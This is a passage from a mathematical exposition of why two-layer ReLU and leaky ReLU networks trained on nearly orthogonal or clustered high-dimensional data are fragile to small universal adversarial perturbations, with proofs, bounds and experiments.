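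$$\eta_2(d-n\kappa)\sum_{v_j<0}|v_j|\,S_j=\eta_2(d-n\kappa)\,A^-,\qquad A^-=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i^-.$$

What remains is to show that $A^-$ is not too small. The network classifies the negative examples correctly, and it needs its negative neurons to do so. For each negative example $i$, a margin of at least 1 requires

$$1\le(d+1)\,a_i^-+(\kappa+1)\,A^-.$$

Let $n_-$ be the number of negative examples. Adding up these $n_-$ inequalities gives $n_-\le\big(d+1+n_-(\kappa+1)\big)A^-$. Since $n_-\ge cn$, it follows that

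$$A^-\ge\frac{cn}{(1+c\rho)(d+1)}.$$

Vardi and colleagues reach the same bound by distinguishing two cases. With

$$\eta_2=\frac{2(1+c\rho)(d+1)}{cn\,(d-n\kappa)}$$

the second stage lowers the output by at least 2. It was exactly 1 at $x_i$, so it is at most $-1$ at $x_i-z$. For a negative example the two kinds of neurons exchange roles, and the same $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ work.

### How large is the perturbation?

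The length of $u$ follows from near-orthogonality. Its squared norm consists of $n$ terms equal to $d$ and cross terms that add up to at most $n^2\kappa$, and the total is at most $2nd$. The condition on $n$ also gives $d-n\kappa\ge(d+1)/6$, from which $\eta_1+\eta_2\le18/(cn)$. Together,

$$\|z\|=(\eta_1+\eta_2)\,\|u\|\le\frac{18}{cn}\sqrt{2nd}=\frac{18\sqrt2}{c}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The perturbation $z$ contains a fraction of order $1/n$ of every training example. Each of these $n$ pieces has length about $\sqrt d/n$. Because the pieces are nearly orthogonal, their sum is only about $\sqrt n$ times as long as one piece, so the perturbation has length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

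In the previous section's example with orthogonal inputs, let $d=10{,}000$, $n=3{,}332$ and $c=\frac12$. Then $\eta_1=0.0001$ and $\eta_2\approx0.0014$, the vector $u$ has length 5,772, and $z$ has length about 8.7. The perturbation lowers the inner product of a positive example with itself from 10,000 to about 9,985 and raises its inner product with each of the 1,666 negative examples from 0 to 15. Each change is small, but the negative neurons add them up.

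At the symmetric KKT point for these data, the output reaches zero after a move of 1.73 and $-1$ after 3.46. The length of 8.7 is therefore about 2.5 times what is needed to reach $-1$, mostly because the proof does not count on any decrease from the positive neurons. The closed formula gives a much looser value of 88, which exceeds half the distance between two inputs (half is 70.7) and would not indicate any fragility. The formula is more useful for showing how the perturbation scales with $d$ and $n$ than for estimating its size at a particular $d$.

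The factor $1/c$ comes from the bound on $A^-$. To flip a positive example the proof relies on the negative neurons, and it knows only that they are strong enough to classify the negative examples. If a single example among $n$ is negative, then $c=1/n$ and the bound becomes of order $\sqrt{dn}$, which says nothing. For classes of comparable size, Vardi and colleagues work out two regimes:

- *Almost orthogonal points.* If $\kappa$ stays bounded and $n$ is of order $d$, the perturbation has size $O(1)$.
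- *Random points.* For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt d\log d$ with high probability. The theorem then allows $n$ of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, and the perturbation has size of order $d^{1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

In both regimes the explicit network with one neuron per example withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

### One perturbation for all points and all networks

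The number of neurons $h$ does not appear in any of these bounds, because the proof works with sums over all positive or all negative neurons, regardless of how many neurons contribute to each sum. The starting weights do not appear either, because the inequalities hold at every KKT point.

The direction of the vector $z$ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and its length depends only on $n$, $d$, $\kappa$ and $c$. Someone who has the training set can therefore compute $z$ without seeing the network. The same $z$, up to sign, flips the predicted label of every training point on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can approach on these data.

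This matches two observations about real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single "universal" perturbation can change a network's predictions on many inputs. Liu and colleagues studied transferability in 2016, meaning that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. In the theorem, both effects have the same cause. Every neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the same training inputs, and the labels and the neuron's output weight determine the signs. The direction $u$ therefore has a predictable effect on every neuron of every such network.

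*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that transfer in practice between models with different architectures and training data. The theorem covers only networks that share a training set, though their widths may differ. For two separate sets of random points with random labels, the two sums would be nearly orthogonal, so the proof would give no reason to expect a perturbation to transfer. Two samples from the same clusters, however, have similar sums, and the perturbation that Frei and colleagues construct for clustered data depends only on the distribution.

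In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that a shortage of dimensions can make networks vulnerable. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the representations overlap, so a perturbation aimed at one concept disturbs others. In their account, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. They present this as an addition to explanations based on the data, and the theorem suggests that both are needed. The theorem applies when there are fewer training points than input dimensions, and also when there are far more neurons than points, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be what makes these networks fragile.

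Universal perturbations can also come from the random initial weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider inputs that lie in a subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the input space, and train only the hidden layer, without biases. Gradient steps add multiples of the training inputs to the weight vectors, so the parts of these vectors orthogonal to the subspace keep their initial values. A signed sum of those parts gives a direction that flips predictions on inputs in the subspace.

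When a constant share of the opposing neurons is active, this perturbation has size on the order of the network's output times $\sqrt{d/\ell}$. The result places no limit on the number of training points, but it requires $\ell$ to exceed the number of neurons by a logarithmic factor, which limits the width. Because the perturbation's direction consists of initial weights, it changes with the random seed, so this argument does not explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks.

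### A version that restricts only the points on the margin

The condition on $n$ excludes large datasets and those with clusters, in which some inner products are close to $d$. Vardi and colleagues therefore add a corollary that imposes conditions on only a subset of the data. Let $I$ be the set of the $m$ training points with margin exactly 1 at a given KKT point. Suppose that the points in $I$ have norm $\sqrt d$, that each class makes up at least a fraction $c$ of them, and that $m\le(d+1)/(3(\kappa_I+1))$, where $\kappa_I$ is the largest absolute inner product between distinct points in $I$. Then a multiple of $\sum_{i\in I}y_ix_i$, of size $O\big(\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}\big)$, flips every point in $I$.

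The proof is almost the same as the original. Points outside $I$ have $\lambda_i=0$ and do not appear in the equations for the weights, so their number, norms and inner products can be arbitrary. The first step of the original proof is unnecessary because the points in $I$ have margin 1 by definition.

The corollary also proves less, since it gives no perturbation for points outside $I$, and the size of the perturbation depends on $m$ instead of $n$. It only partly explains transferability, because two KKT points for the same data can have different sets $I$, and the perturbation then differs between the networks.

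Frei and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that it is "not clear a priori when this assumption is likely to hold", since one has to train the network to know $I$. Melamed and colleagues likewise note that it is hard to tell how many points will lie on the margin, because the answer can change with the data and with the network. The limited evidence they cite is discouraging for the corollary. Haim and colleagues found in 2022 that a large portion of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lies on the margin of a trained network, and experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest the same for random data.

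### Experiments with more points than the theorem allows

Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with random labels. The dimension $d$ ranged from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. For each dimension, they used datasets of size $d^{0.5}$, $d^{0.8}$, $d$, $d^{1.2}$ and $d^{1.5}$, or about 32 to 31,600 points at $d=1{,}000$. The networks had 1,000 hidden neurons, and each experiment used five random seeds.

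Getting close to a KKT point takes an extremely small loss. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent on the exponential loss, in batches of 5,000, until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Gradients almost vanish at such losses, so the learning rate started at $10^{-5}$ and rose by 10% every 100 iterations. Even then, the outputs on the margin points did not become exactly equal, so a point counted as on the margin if its output times its label was within 10% of the smallest such value in the dataset.

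For each trained network, the perturbation direction is the sum of label times input over the margin points. Fragility is measured by how far one has to move along this single direction to change the network's classification of all those points.

- The required perturbation was much smaller than $\sqrt d$ for every dataset size.
- With $d^{0.5}$ points, all of them lay on the margin. With the larger datasets, at least 92% did.
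- In a separate test with $n=d$, the required size was nearly the same for widths from 100 to 8,000.

One small perturbation therefore flipped at least 92% of the training points, even with about 30 times as many points as dimensions. The logistic loss and Gaussian inputs gave similar results.

The proof covers none of these runs. Vardi and colleagues treat the datasets of size $d^{0.5}$ as covered by the theorem, which is correct up to logarithms and constants. But with $n=\sqrt d$, the exact inequality requires every inner product to be below about $\sqrt d/3$, and the inner product of two random points typically has size $\sqrt d$. The corollary does not cover the large datasets either. At $d=1{,}000$ it allows at most 333 margin points, even if they are exactly orthogonal, but more than 29,000 of the 31,600 points were within 10% of the margin.

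The explicit robust network needs one neuron per example, so 1,000 neurons are too few for 31,600 points. For the runs on the larger datasets, it is therefore unclear whether training missed a robust network of the same width or whether none exists. In the test with different widths, the widest networks had 8,000 neurons for at most 1,000 points, which is more than enough, and they were just as fragile.

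### Is the limit on the number of points necessary?

Vardi and colleagues say their proof needs the limit for technical reasons. They conjecture that it can be "significantly relaxed" and cite their experiments as support. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture by late 2026.

The closest results concern clusters. The theorem of Frei and colleagues allows many more training points than dimensions, but it puts a similar limit on the number of clusters. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves non-robustness for gradient descent itself, again on clustered data. Smorodinsky and colleagues reviewed work on non-robust KKT points in March 2026 and gave the results of Frei and colleagues and of Melamed and colleagues as examples, but neither result settles the conjecture. Smorodinsky and colleagues' own example, which has two points on a line and the best possible robust radius, is not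 a counterexample. Moving either point by 2 takes it to the other's position and flips its label, and the theorem's formula predicts a perturbation of this order for two points in one dimension.

The limit might be too strict, because the proof requires $y_ix_i\cdot u$ to be positive for every example and ensures this by assuming that all the cross terms have the worst possible sign. With random inputs and labels, most of these terms cancel, so their sum is typically of size $\sqrt{nd}$, far below $n\kappa$, and does not reach $d$ until $n$ is close to $d$. For larger $n$, many examples do have the wrong sign. But $w_j\cdot u$ is a weighted sum over examples, and the plain average of $y_ix_i\cdot u$ is $\|u\|^2/n$, which is never negative. If the multipliers $\lambda_i$ do not favour the examples with the wrong sign, $u$ still affects each neuron in the way the proof needs.

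Turning this into a proof would require controlling the multipliers, which the current argument doesn't need to do because it treats each example separately. The step that shows all points lie on the margin would also need replacing, because it uses the same worst-case estimate. Its conclusion may be false for large datasets, since a few percent of the points in the experiments were not within 10% of the margin.

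## What happens with leaky ReLU activations?

The proof for ReLU networks shows that every possible limit of training is fragile, but it doesn't identify the limit. A small change to the activation makes this possible. The leaky ReLU is

$$\phi(z)=\max(z,\gamma z),\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

which passes positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by $\gamma$. In a separate paper from the one on clusters, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that on nearly orthogonal data these networks converge in direction to a single solution, and that its decision boundary is flat.

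### The theorem

Their network has no biases, and training changes only the hidden weight vectors $w_j$. Each output weight keeps its initial value, either $1/\sqrt h$ or $-1/\sqrt h$. Let $h_+$ and $h_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative neurons, with at least one of each. The margin problem now minimizes $\frac12\sum_j\|w_j\|^2$. For inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, the theorem is:

*Suppose that $3n\kappa\le\gamma^3d$. Then gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss, from any starting weights, drives the loss to zero and converges in direction to a KKT point at which*

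- *every training example has margin exactly 1;*
- *all positive neurons share one weight vector $w_+$ and all negative neurons share one weight vector $w_-$, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2;*
- *the predicted label of any input $x$ is the sign of $z\cdot x$, where $z=(h_+w_+-h_-w_-)/\sqrt h$.*

*This KKT point is the only one, and it is the global optimum of the margin problem.*

If the norms vary between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the condition becomes $R_{\min}^2\ge3\gamma^{-3}(R_{\max}/R_{\min})^2\,n\kappa$.

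Unlike the ReLU theorem, this one does not have to assume that training fits the data. A leaky neuron's slope is always at least $\gamma$, so it cannot get stuck as an inactive ReLU neuron can. Frei and colleagues prove that the average loss falls below $(\ln2)/n$ in finite time, which is enough to apply the general convergence theorem.

The drawback is the factor $\gamma^3$, which limits how many points the theorem allows. With $\gamma=\frac12$ it allows $d/(24\kappa)$ points, but with $\gamma=0.01$, a common default in software, it allows only $d/(3{,}000{,}000\,\kappa)$, so the inputs must be almost exactly orthogonal. For standard Gaussian inputs, the condition holds with high probability if $n$ is at most of order $\gamma^3\sqrt{d/\log n}$. The constants matter, since 100 Gaussian inputs with $\gamma=\frac12$ require $d$ to be roughly 80 million.

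### Why the slope has to be nonzero

The KKT equation for a neuron is the same as before, without the bias:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \gamma\le\phi'_{ij}\le1.$$

In a ReLU network, the activation's slope can be zero, so an example with a positive multiplier may not contribute to some neurons, and two neurons of the same sign may combine different examples. In a leaky network, an example with a positive multiplier contributes to every neuron. The proof uses this to bound the multipliers above and below.

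Let $\xi_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{h}\sum_j\phi'_{ij}$, which lies between $\gamma\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i$, and let $r$ be the example with the largest $\xi_i$. Its multiplier is positive, so its margin is exactly 1. Its own terms add at least $\gamma d\,\xi_r$ to that margin, because $\phi$ rises by at least $\gamma$ times any increase in its input. The other examples take away at most $n\kappa\,\xi_r$. Therefore

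$$1\ge(\gamma d-n\kappa)\,\xi_r\ge\tfrac23\gamma d\,\xi_r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \xi_r\le\frac{3}{2\gamma d}.$$

No multiplier can then exceed $3/(2\gamma^2d)$. On the other hand, each example needs a margin of at least 1, which requires

$$1\le d\,\xi_i+n\kappa\,\xi_r\le d\,\xi_i+\tfrac12\gamma^2.$$

Every $\lambda_i$ is therefore greater than $1/(2d)$. Since no multiplier is zero, every example has margin exactly 1.

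These bounds also determine the sign of each neuron's input. When a positive neuron receives a positive example, the example's own term is greater than $\gamma/(2\sqrt h)$, and the other terms add up to at most $\gamma/(2\sqrt h)$ in absolute value. The input is therefore positive, and the same calculation gives a negative input on every negative example. All the slopes are now known to be either 1 or $\gamma$, which leaves only one possible weight vector for each sign:

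$$w_+=\frac1{\sqrt h}\Big(\sum_{y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i\Big),\qquad w_-=\frac1{\sqrt h}\Big(\sum_{y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i\Big).$$

The boundary is flat because $\phi$ is strictly increasing. Let $A=h_+w_+\cdot x/\sqrt h$ and $B=h_-w_-\cdot x/\sqrt h$. The output is $\phi(A)-\phi(B)$, which is positive exactly when $A>B$, that is, when $z\cdot x>0$.

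This last step fails for the ReLU, whose output is zero wherever $A$ and $B$ are both negative. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, illustrated the difference using two neurons in the plane with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and opposite output weights. The leaky network's boundary is the line where the two coordinates are equal. The ReLU network outputs zero on the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, so its boundary bends whether zero is labeled positive or negative. Frei and colleagues conjecture that trained ReLU networks may likewise lack a linear boundary on nearly orthogonal data.

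### From a flat boundary to a small robust radius

Fragility follows from Frei and colleagues' theorem in a few lines, but they do not include that argument in this paper or prove anything else about robustness. They write that the results of Vardi and colleagues on ReLU networks have no "clear implications" for their setting.

Inserting the formulas for $w_+$ and $w_-$ into $z$ gives

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad s_i>0.$$

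For a positive example $s_i=\lambda_i(h_++\gamma h_-)/h$, and for a negative one $h_+$ and $h_-$ change places. Suppose first that the inputs are exactly orthogonal and that all the coefficients equal some number $s$. The distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $|z\cdot x_i|/\|z\|$. In the numerator only the example's own term survives, which leaves $sd$. The denominator is the length of a sum of $n$ orthogonal vectors of length $s\sqrt d$, which is $s\sqrt{nd}$. So the distance is

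$$\frac{sd}{s\sqrt{nd}}=\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

With 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, the robust radius is 10, while the best possible order is $\sqrt d=100$. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and the network has as many positive as negative neurons, the coefficients are equal and the value of 10 is exact.

For nearly orthogonal inputs the margins give a bound directly. At a positive example $A>0>B$ and $A-\gamma B=1$, so $z\cdot x_i=A-B$ lies between 1 and $1/\gamma$. By symmetry, $y_iz\cdot x_i$ lies in the same range for every example. Let $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$ as before. Adding up the examples gives $z\cdot u\ge n$, hence $\|z\|\ge n/\|u\|$, and the robust radius at any training point is at most

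$$\frac{\|u\|}{\gamma n}\le\frac1\gamma\sqrt{1+\frac{\gamma^3}3}\,\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

For $\gamma=\frac12$ and the same $n$ and $d$, this is 20.4. Moving positive examples along $-u$ and negative ones along $+u$ by slightly more than this distance flips all their predicted labels, so the perturbation is again universal. Unlike the bound in the ReLU theorem, this one does not depend on the share of the smaller class.

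Every linear classifier through the origin has this limitation, not just the one that training selects. For any vector $z$ that classifies all the points correctly, the average distance to the boundary is $z\cdot u/(n\|z\|)$, which is at most $\|u\|/n$. On exactly orthogonal data, this bound equals $\sqrt{d/n}$. A network therefore needs a curved or bent boundary to be robust.

Can a leaky ReLU network have such a boundary? The explicit robust network for nearly orthogonal data uses ReLU neurons with negative biases, and the theorem's networks have no biases at all. Both differences are easy to remove. Two leaky neurons reproduce one ReLU neuron, because

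$$\max(0,t)=\frac{\phi(t)+\gamma\,\phi(-t)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The theorem also applies to networks with trained hidden biases if we again treat each bias as the weight of an extra input coordinate. It then requires $3n(\kappa+1)\le\gamma^3(d+1)$, which is the ReLU condition tightened by a factor of $\gamma^3$. The boundary is still flat but may not pass through the origin. If the two classes are the same size, the bias cancels out of the average distance, and the bound $\|u\|/n$ still holds.

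Suppose there are 100 orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions, 50 from each class, and $\gamma=\frac12$. Some network of 200 leaky neurons withstands every perturbation smaller than 50 at every training point. But gradient flow on the hidden weights and biases of a network of the same size approaches a network whose average robust radius is at most 10.

### Which linear classifier does training reach?

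The limit is close to the linear classifier with the largest margin, but need not equal it. Let $z^*$ be the shortest vector with $y_iz^*\cdot x_i\ge1$ for all $i$, and let $\beta=\sqrt{\min(h_+,h_-)/\max(h_+,h_-)}$. Frei and colleagues show that $\|z\|\le\frac{2}{\beta+\gamma}\|z^*\|$. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and $\gamma=\frac12$, $z$ is at most a third longer than $z^*$.

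Their counterexample to exact margin maximization has three inputs of norm 1. Two of them have inner product $-\varepsilon$, and the other pairs are orthogonal. The maximum-margin classifier's decision boundary would be equally far from all three. The trained network's distances differ, but by only 0.2% for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, used the same theorem to study networks that fit wrong labels and still predict well. They needed to know how evenly $z$ weights the examples. For inputs of equal norm with $d\ge pn\kappa$ and $p\ge3\gamma^{-3}$, and with equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, they proved

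$$\frac{\max_is_i}{\min_is_i}\le\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big(1+\frac2{\gamma p-2}\Big).$$

For $\gamma=\frac12$ and $p=24$, the ratio is at most 4.8, so no small group of examples can dominate the boundary. The bound is loose: as the inputs become orthogonal, it tends to 4 while the true ratio tends to 1. The bound holds for any labels, including wrong ones, because the condition involves only the inputs.

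A linear boundary can also make the network inaccurate. Frei and colleagues give the example of four noisy clusters centred at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are orthogonal and have equal norm. The clusters at $\pm\mu_1$ have one label and those at $\pm\mu_2$ have the other, so every linear classifier is wrong on half of new inputs. If the dimension is large enough compared with the number of examples and the norm of the cluster means is not too large, the training data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the leaky network fits them perfectly but does no better than chance on new inputs.

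### Gradient descent with steps of finite size

Practical training takes a finite number of discrete steps, so the weight matrix never has rank exactly 2. Researchers instead use the stable rank, which is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Adding many tiny components changes it little. Frei and colleagues analysed gradient descent for a smoothed leaky ReLU and found that, if the starting weights are small enough, the stable rank falls below a constant after one step and stays there.

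They also trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons and biases on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from nearly orthogonal. With a standard initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25, although accuracy was almost the same.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) studied both activations without the smoothing, again on nearly orthogonal data. They proved that under gradient descent the stable rank of the weights converges to 1 for the leaky ReLU, but only that it stays below a constant for the ReLU. Under both activations, all training examples end up with the same margin relative to the size of the weights.

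The stable rank of 1 describes the positive and the negative neurons as separate matrices, so it is consistent with having two different vectors $w_+$ and $w_-$. Within each group, the neurons become parallel. If the inputs are orthogonal, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, the limit of the matrix of all neurons under gradient flow has stable rank $2(1+\gamma^2)/(1+\gamma)^2$, or about 1.11 for $\gamma=\frac12$.

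The constant bound for the ReLU is weaker, but it still implies that gradient descent on orthogonal data ends far from the explicit robust network when $n$ is large, because that network has stable rank $n$. Other robust networks might have a low stable rank, so the bound alone does not prove that the trained network is non-robust.

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) covers a much more general discrete-step setting: stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size on deep networks without biases, including ReLU networks. Once the network classifies the data correctly with a positive normalized margin, its normalized weights converge to the set of critical points of that margin. On data that satisfy the assumptions of the leaky ReLU theorem, there is only one KKT point, so this result suggests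 that stochastic training approaches the same linear classifier as gradient flow.

A different loss can change the weighting of the examples. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study the squared loss, which requires a network to reproduce each label exactly. Their main results concern ReLU networks, but they note that a single leaky neuron follows the solution of smallest norm. To output $-1$, such a neuron needs an input of $-1/\gamma$. For 100 orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, half from each class, and $\gamma=\frac12$, the boundary is then about 6.3 from every positive example and 12.6 from every negative one. Both distances are still of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, as they must be for any linear boundary.

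The choice of optimizer may matter more. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, on two-layer ReLU networks and Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent produced a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, so ReLU networks can also learn linear boundaries on some data. Adam produced a nonlinear boundary closer to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier. Adam therefore avoided the linear boundary that makes fragility inevitable on nearly orthogonal data, though greater accuracy does not by itself imply a larger robust radius.

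## Does the result hold for new examples from clustered data?

The ReLU theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only the inputs the network trained on, and only datasets with fewer examples than dimensions. But people use classifiers on new inputs, and datasets often have more examples than dimensions. The limit on the number of examples also leaves the cause of the fragility unclear. A few nearly orthogonal points cover very little of a high-dimensional space, so with enough data the network might no longer be vulnerable to small perturbations.

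Frei and colleagues raised this doubt in their paper on clusters, and their theorem removes both restrictions. It requires the cluster means, rather than the individual examples, to be nearly orthogonal, so each cluster can contain many examples.

### The clustered data

The distribution has $k$ clusters with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, and cluster $q$ carries the label $y^{(q)}=\pm1$. To draw an example, one picks a cluster at random, each with the same probability, and adds Gaussian noise to its mean:

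$$x=\mu_q+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2I_d),\qquad y=y^{(q)}.$$

Both labels occur. In this section $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, while $\sigma'_{ij}$ remains the slope of neuron $j$ at example $i$. The symbol $\kappa$ now stands for the largest absolute inner product between two different means. With $\Delta=4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d$, the paper's Assumption 2.2 is:

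- $\|\mu_q\|=\sqrt d$ for every cluster;
- $0<\sigma\le1$;
- $k(\kappa+\Delta+1)\le\dfrac{d-\Delta+1}{10}$.

With high probability, noise changes the inner product of any two different training examples by at most $\Delta$. The inner product is then at most $\kappa+\Delta$ in absolute value for examples from different clusters, and at least $d-\Delta$ for examples from the same cluster, so the inequality adds $\Delta$ on the left and subtracts it on the right. The inequality keeps the combined interference from all clusters below a tenth of the support that an example gets from its own cluster.

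Frei and colleagues give three settings that satisfy the assumption in high dimensions:

- If the means are random points on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and $\sigma=1$, there can be about $\sqrt d$ clusters, up to logarithmic factors.
- If the means are exactly orthogonal and $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, there can be about $d$ clusters, again up to logarithmic factors.
- If there are only a few clusters, the inner products between their means can be almost of order $d$.

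When $\sigma=1$, the assumption requires a dimension of about 1.4 million even for two clusters with orthogonal means. The dimension can be lower when there is less noise. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the assumption allows 26 clusters with orthogonal means. Each example is then about 1 away from its cluster's mean, and the means are 141 apart.

The assumptions of Gaussian noise and equal norms are mostly for convenience. Other noise would also work if its length is at most about $\sqrt d$ and its component in any fixed direction is at most about 1, up to logarithmic factors.

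### Accurate and fragile at the same time

The paper states accuracy and fragility as separate theorems, but both hold for the same training sets:

*Let the training set contain $n\ge k\ln^2(d)$ examples, and let each label belong to at least $ck$ clusters, for some $c>0$. With probability at least*

$$1-\big(3n^2d^{-\ln(d)/2}+n^2e^{-d/16}+d^{1-\ln(d)}\big)$$

*over the training set, every KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, at any width, has two properties:*

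- *It classifies a new example correctly with probability at least $1-4n\,d^{-\ln(d)/2}$.*
- *There is a vector $z=\eta\sum_q y^{(q)}\mu_q$ with $\eta>0$ and $\|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}\big)$ such that, with at least the same probability over a new example $(x,y)$, the network assigns different labels to $x$ and $x-yz$.*

The term $d^{-\ln(d)/2}$ shrinks faster than any power of $d$. In the example with 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem requires at least 2,206 training examples, and it also holds for a million, 100 times the number of dimensions. The chance of drawing an unsuitable training set of that size is about one in a million. Otherwise, the network misclassifies a new example with probability below $2\times10^{-12}$.

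The lower limit on $n$ makes it very likely that the training set includes examples from every cluster. A set of $n$ examples misses a given cluster with probability at most $e^{-n/k}$, which is at most $d^{-\ln d}$ here. No learning method can reliably determine the label of a cluster without training examples from it, so the limit is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem also needs an upper limit on $n$, because its probabilities become useless when $n$ is too large. The limit is mild, since $n$ may grow as any fixed power of $d$. With exponentially many examples, a few would land near the centre of a cluster with the opposite label, and a network that fits every example would have to fit those too. Frei and colleagues expect this limit to be very hard to remove.

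On these clusters, no KKT point fits the training set and still predicts badly on new examples. This is less obvious than it may look. The data are easy to classify, since with $u=\sum_q y^{(q)}\mu_q$, the sign of $u\cdot x$ is the correct label for nearly every new example. But a wide network can fit the training set in many ways, and earlier work had found settings in which trained ReLU networks fit their data and still predict badly.

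For random means with $\sigma=1$, about $\sqrt d$ clusters, and classes of comparable size, the perturbation has length about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The noise in each example is much longer, about $\sqrt d$, but its component along $u$ is only about 1, while the perturbation lies entirely along $u$.

The direction of $z$ depends only on the cluster means and their labels, so the same $z$ works even on networks trained on separate samples.

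### Every cluster gets a similar weight

The earlier proof began by showing that every training point has margin exactly 1. For clusters this step can fail: some examples may have larger margins, in which case their multipliers $\lambda_i$ are zero. Frei and colleagues therefore add up the coefficients over each cluster:

$$A_q^+=\sum_{i\in q}\lambda_i\sum_{v_j>0}v_j^2\sigma'_{ij},\qquad A_q^-=\sum_{i\in q}\lambda_i\sum_{v_j<0}v_j^2\sigma'_{ij}.$$

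The KKT equations don't determine how a cluster's total is divided among its examples, but they restrict the totals to a narrow range. Let $\rho=k(\kappa+\Delta+1)/(d-\Delta+1)$, which is at most $\frac1{10}$ by assumption.

**No total is too large.** Let $\alpha$ be the largest of the $2k$ totals, and suppose it is $A_r^+$; the other case is symmetric. Cluster $r$ cannot be negative, because the argument for single examples in the earlier proof would then give $\alpha\le\rho\alpha$.

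So cluster $r$ is positive, and at least one of its examples has a positive multiplier and therefore margin 1. At this example, the cluster itself adds at least $(d-\Delta+1)\alpha$ to the output through the positive neurons. The other clusters can take away at most $\rho(d-\Delta+1)\alpha$ there, and the negative neurons can take away as much again. Hence

$$1\ge(1-2\rho)(d-\Delta+1)\,\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha\le\frac{1}{(1-2\rho)(d-\Delta+1)}\le\frac{5}{4(d-\Delta+1)}.$$

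**No positive cluster has too small a total in the positive neurons.** Every example in a positive cluster $q$ has a margin of at least 1, and only the positive neurons can supply it. The cluster itself supplies at most $(3d+\Delta+1)A_q^+$. The factor 3 allows for the product of an example with itself, because noise can raise the squared norm from $d$ to about $3d$. All the other clusters together supply at most $k(\kappa+\Delta+1)\alpha\le\rho/(1-2\rho)\le\frac18$. Therefore

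$$A_q^+\ge\frac{7}{8(3d+\Delta+1)},$$

and the same bound holds for $A_q^-$ if cluster $q$ is negative.

The assumption also implies $\Delta\le d/21$, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 4.6. Every cluster therefore has a comparable total weight in the neurons of its own sign, regardless of how many of its examples were in the training set, how many of them lie on the margin, or how many neurons the network has.

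### From a correct label to a flipped one

Let $x$ be a new example from a positive cluster $r$. With high probability, its inner product with every training example in cluster $r$ is within $\Delta$ of $d$, and its inner product with every other training example is at most $\kappa+\Delta$ in absolute value. The same estimates then apply to $x$ as to a training point. Cluster $r$ adds at least $(d-\Delta+1)A_r^+$ to the output. The other clusters can take away at most $\frac18$ through the positive neurons and another $\frac18$ through the negative ones:

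$$N_\theta(x)\ge\frac78\cdot\frac{d-\Delta+1}{3d+\Delta+1}-\frac14\ge\frac78\cdot\frac5{16}-\frac14\approx0.02.$$

The output is positive, so the label is correct, but the estimate only barely proves this. If the 10 in the assumption were a 9, these inequalities would guarantee a positive output only if the noise were almost zero. The output is also at most $(d+\Delta+1)\alpha+\frac18\le1.5$. This upper bound matters for fragility because if the output at $x$ were large, it could decrease a lot without changing the label.

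Now move $x$ in the direction $-u$. With $S_j=|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}$ as before and $D=d-\Delta-k(\kappa+\Delta)$, the KKT equations give

$$w_j\cdot u\ge D\,S_j\ \text{ for positive neurons},\qquad w_j\cdot u\le-D\,S_j\ \text{ for negative ones},$$

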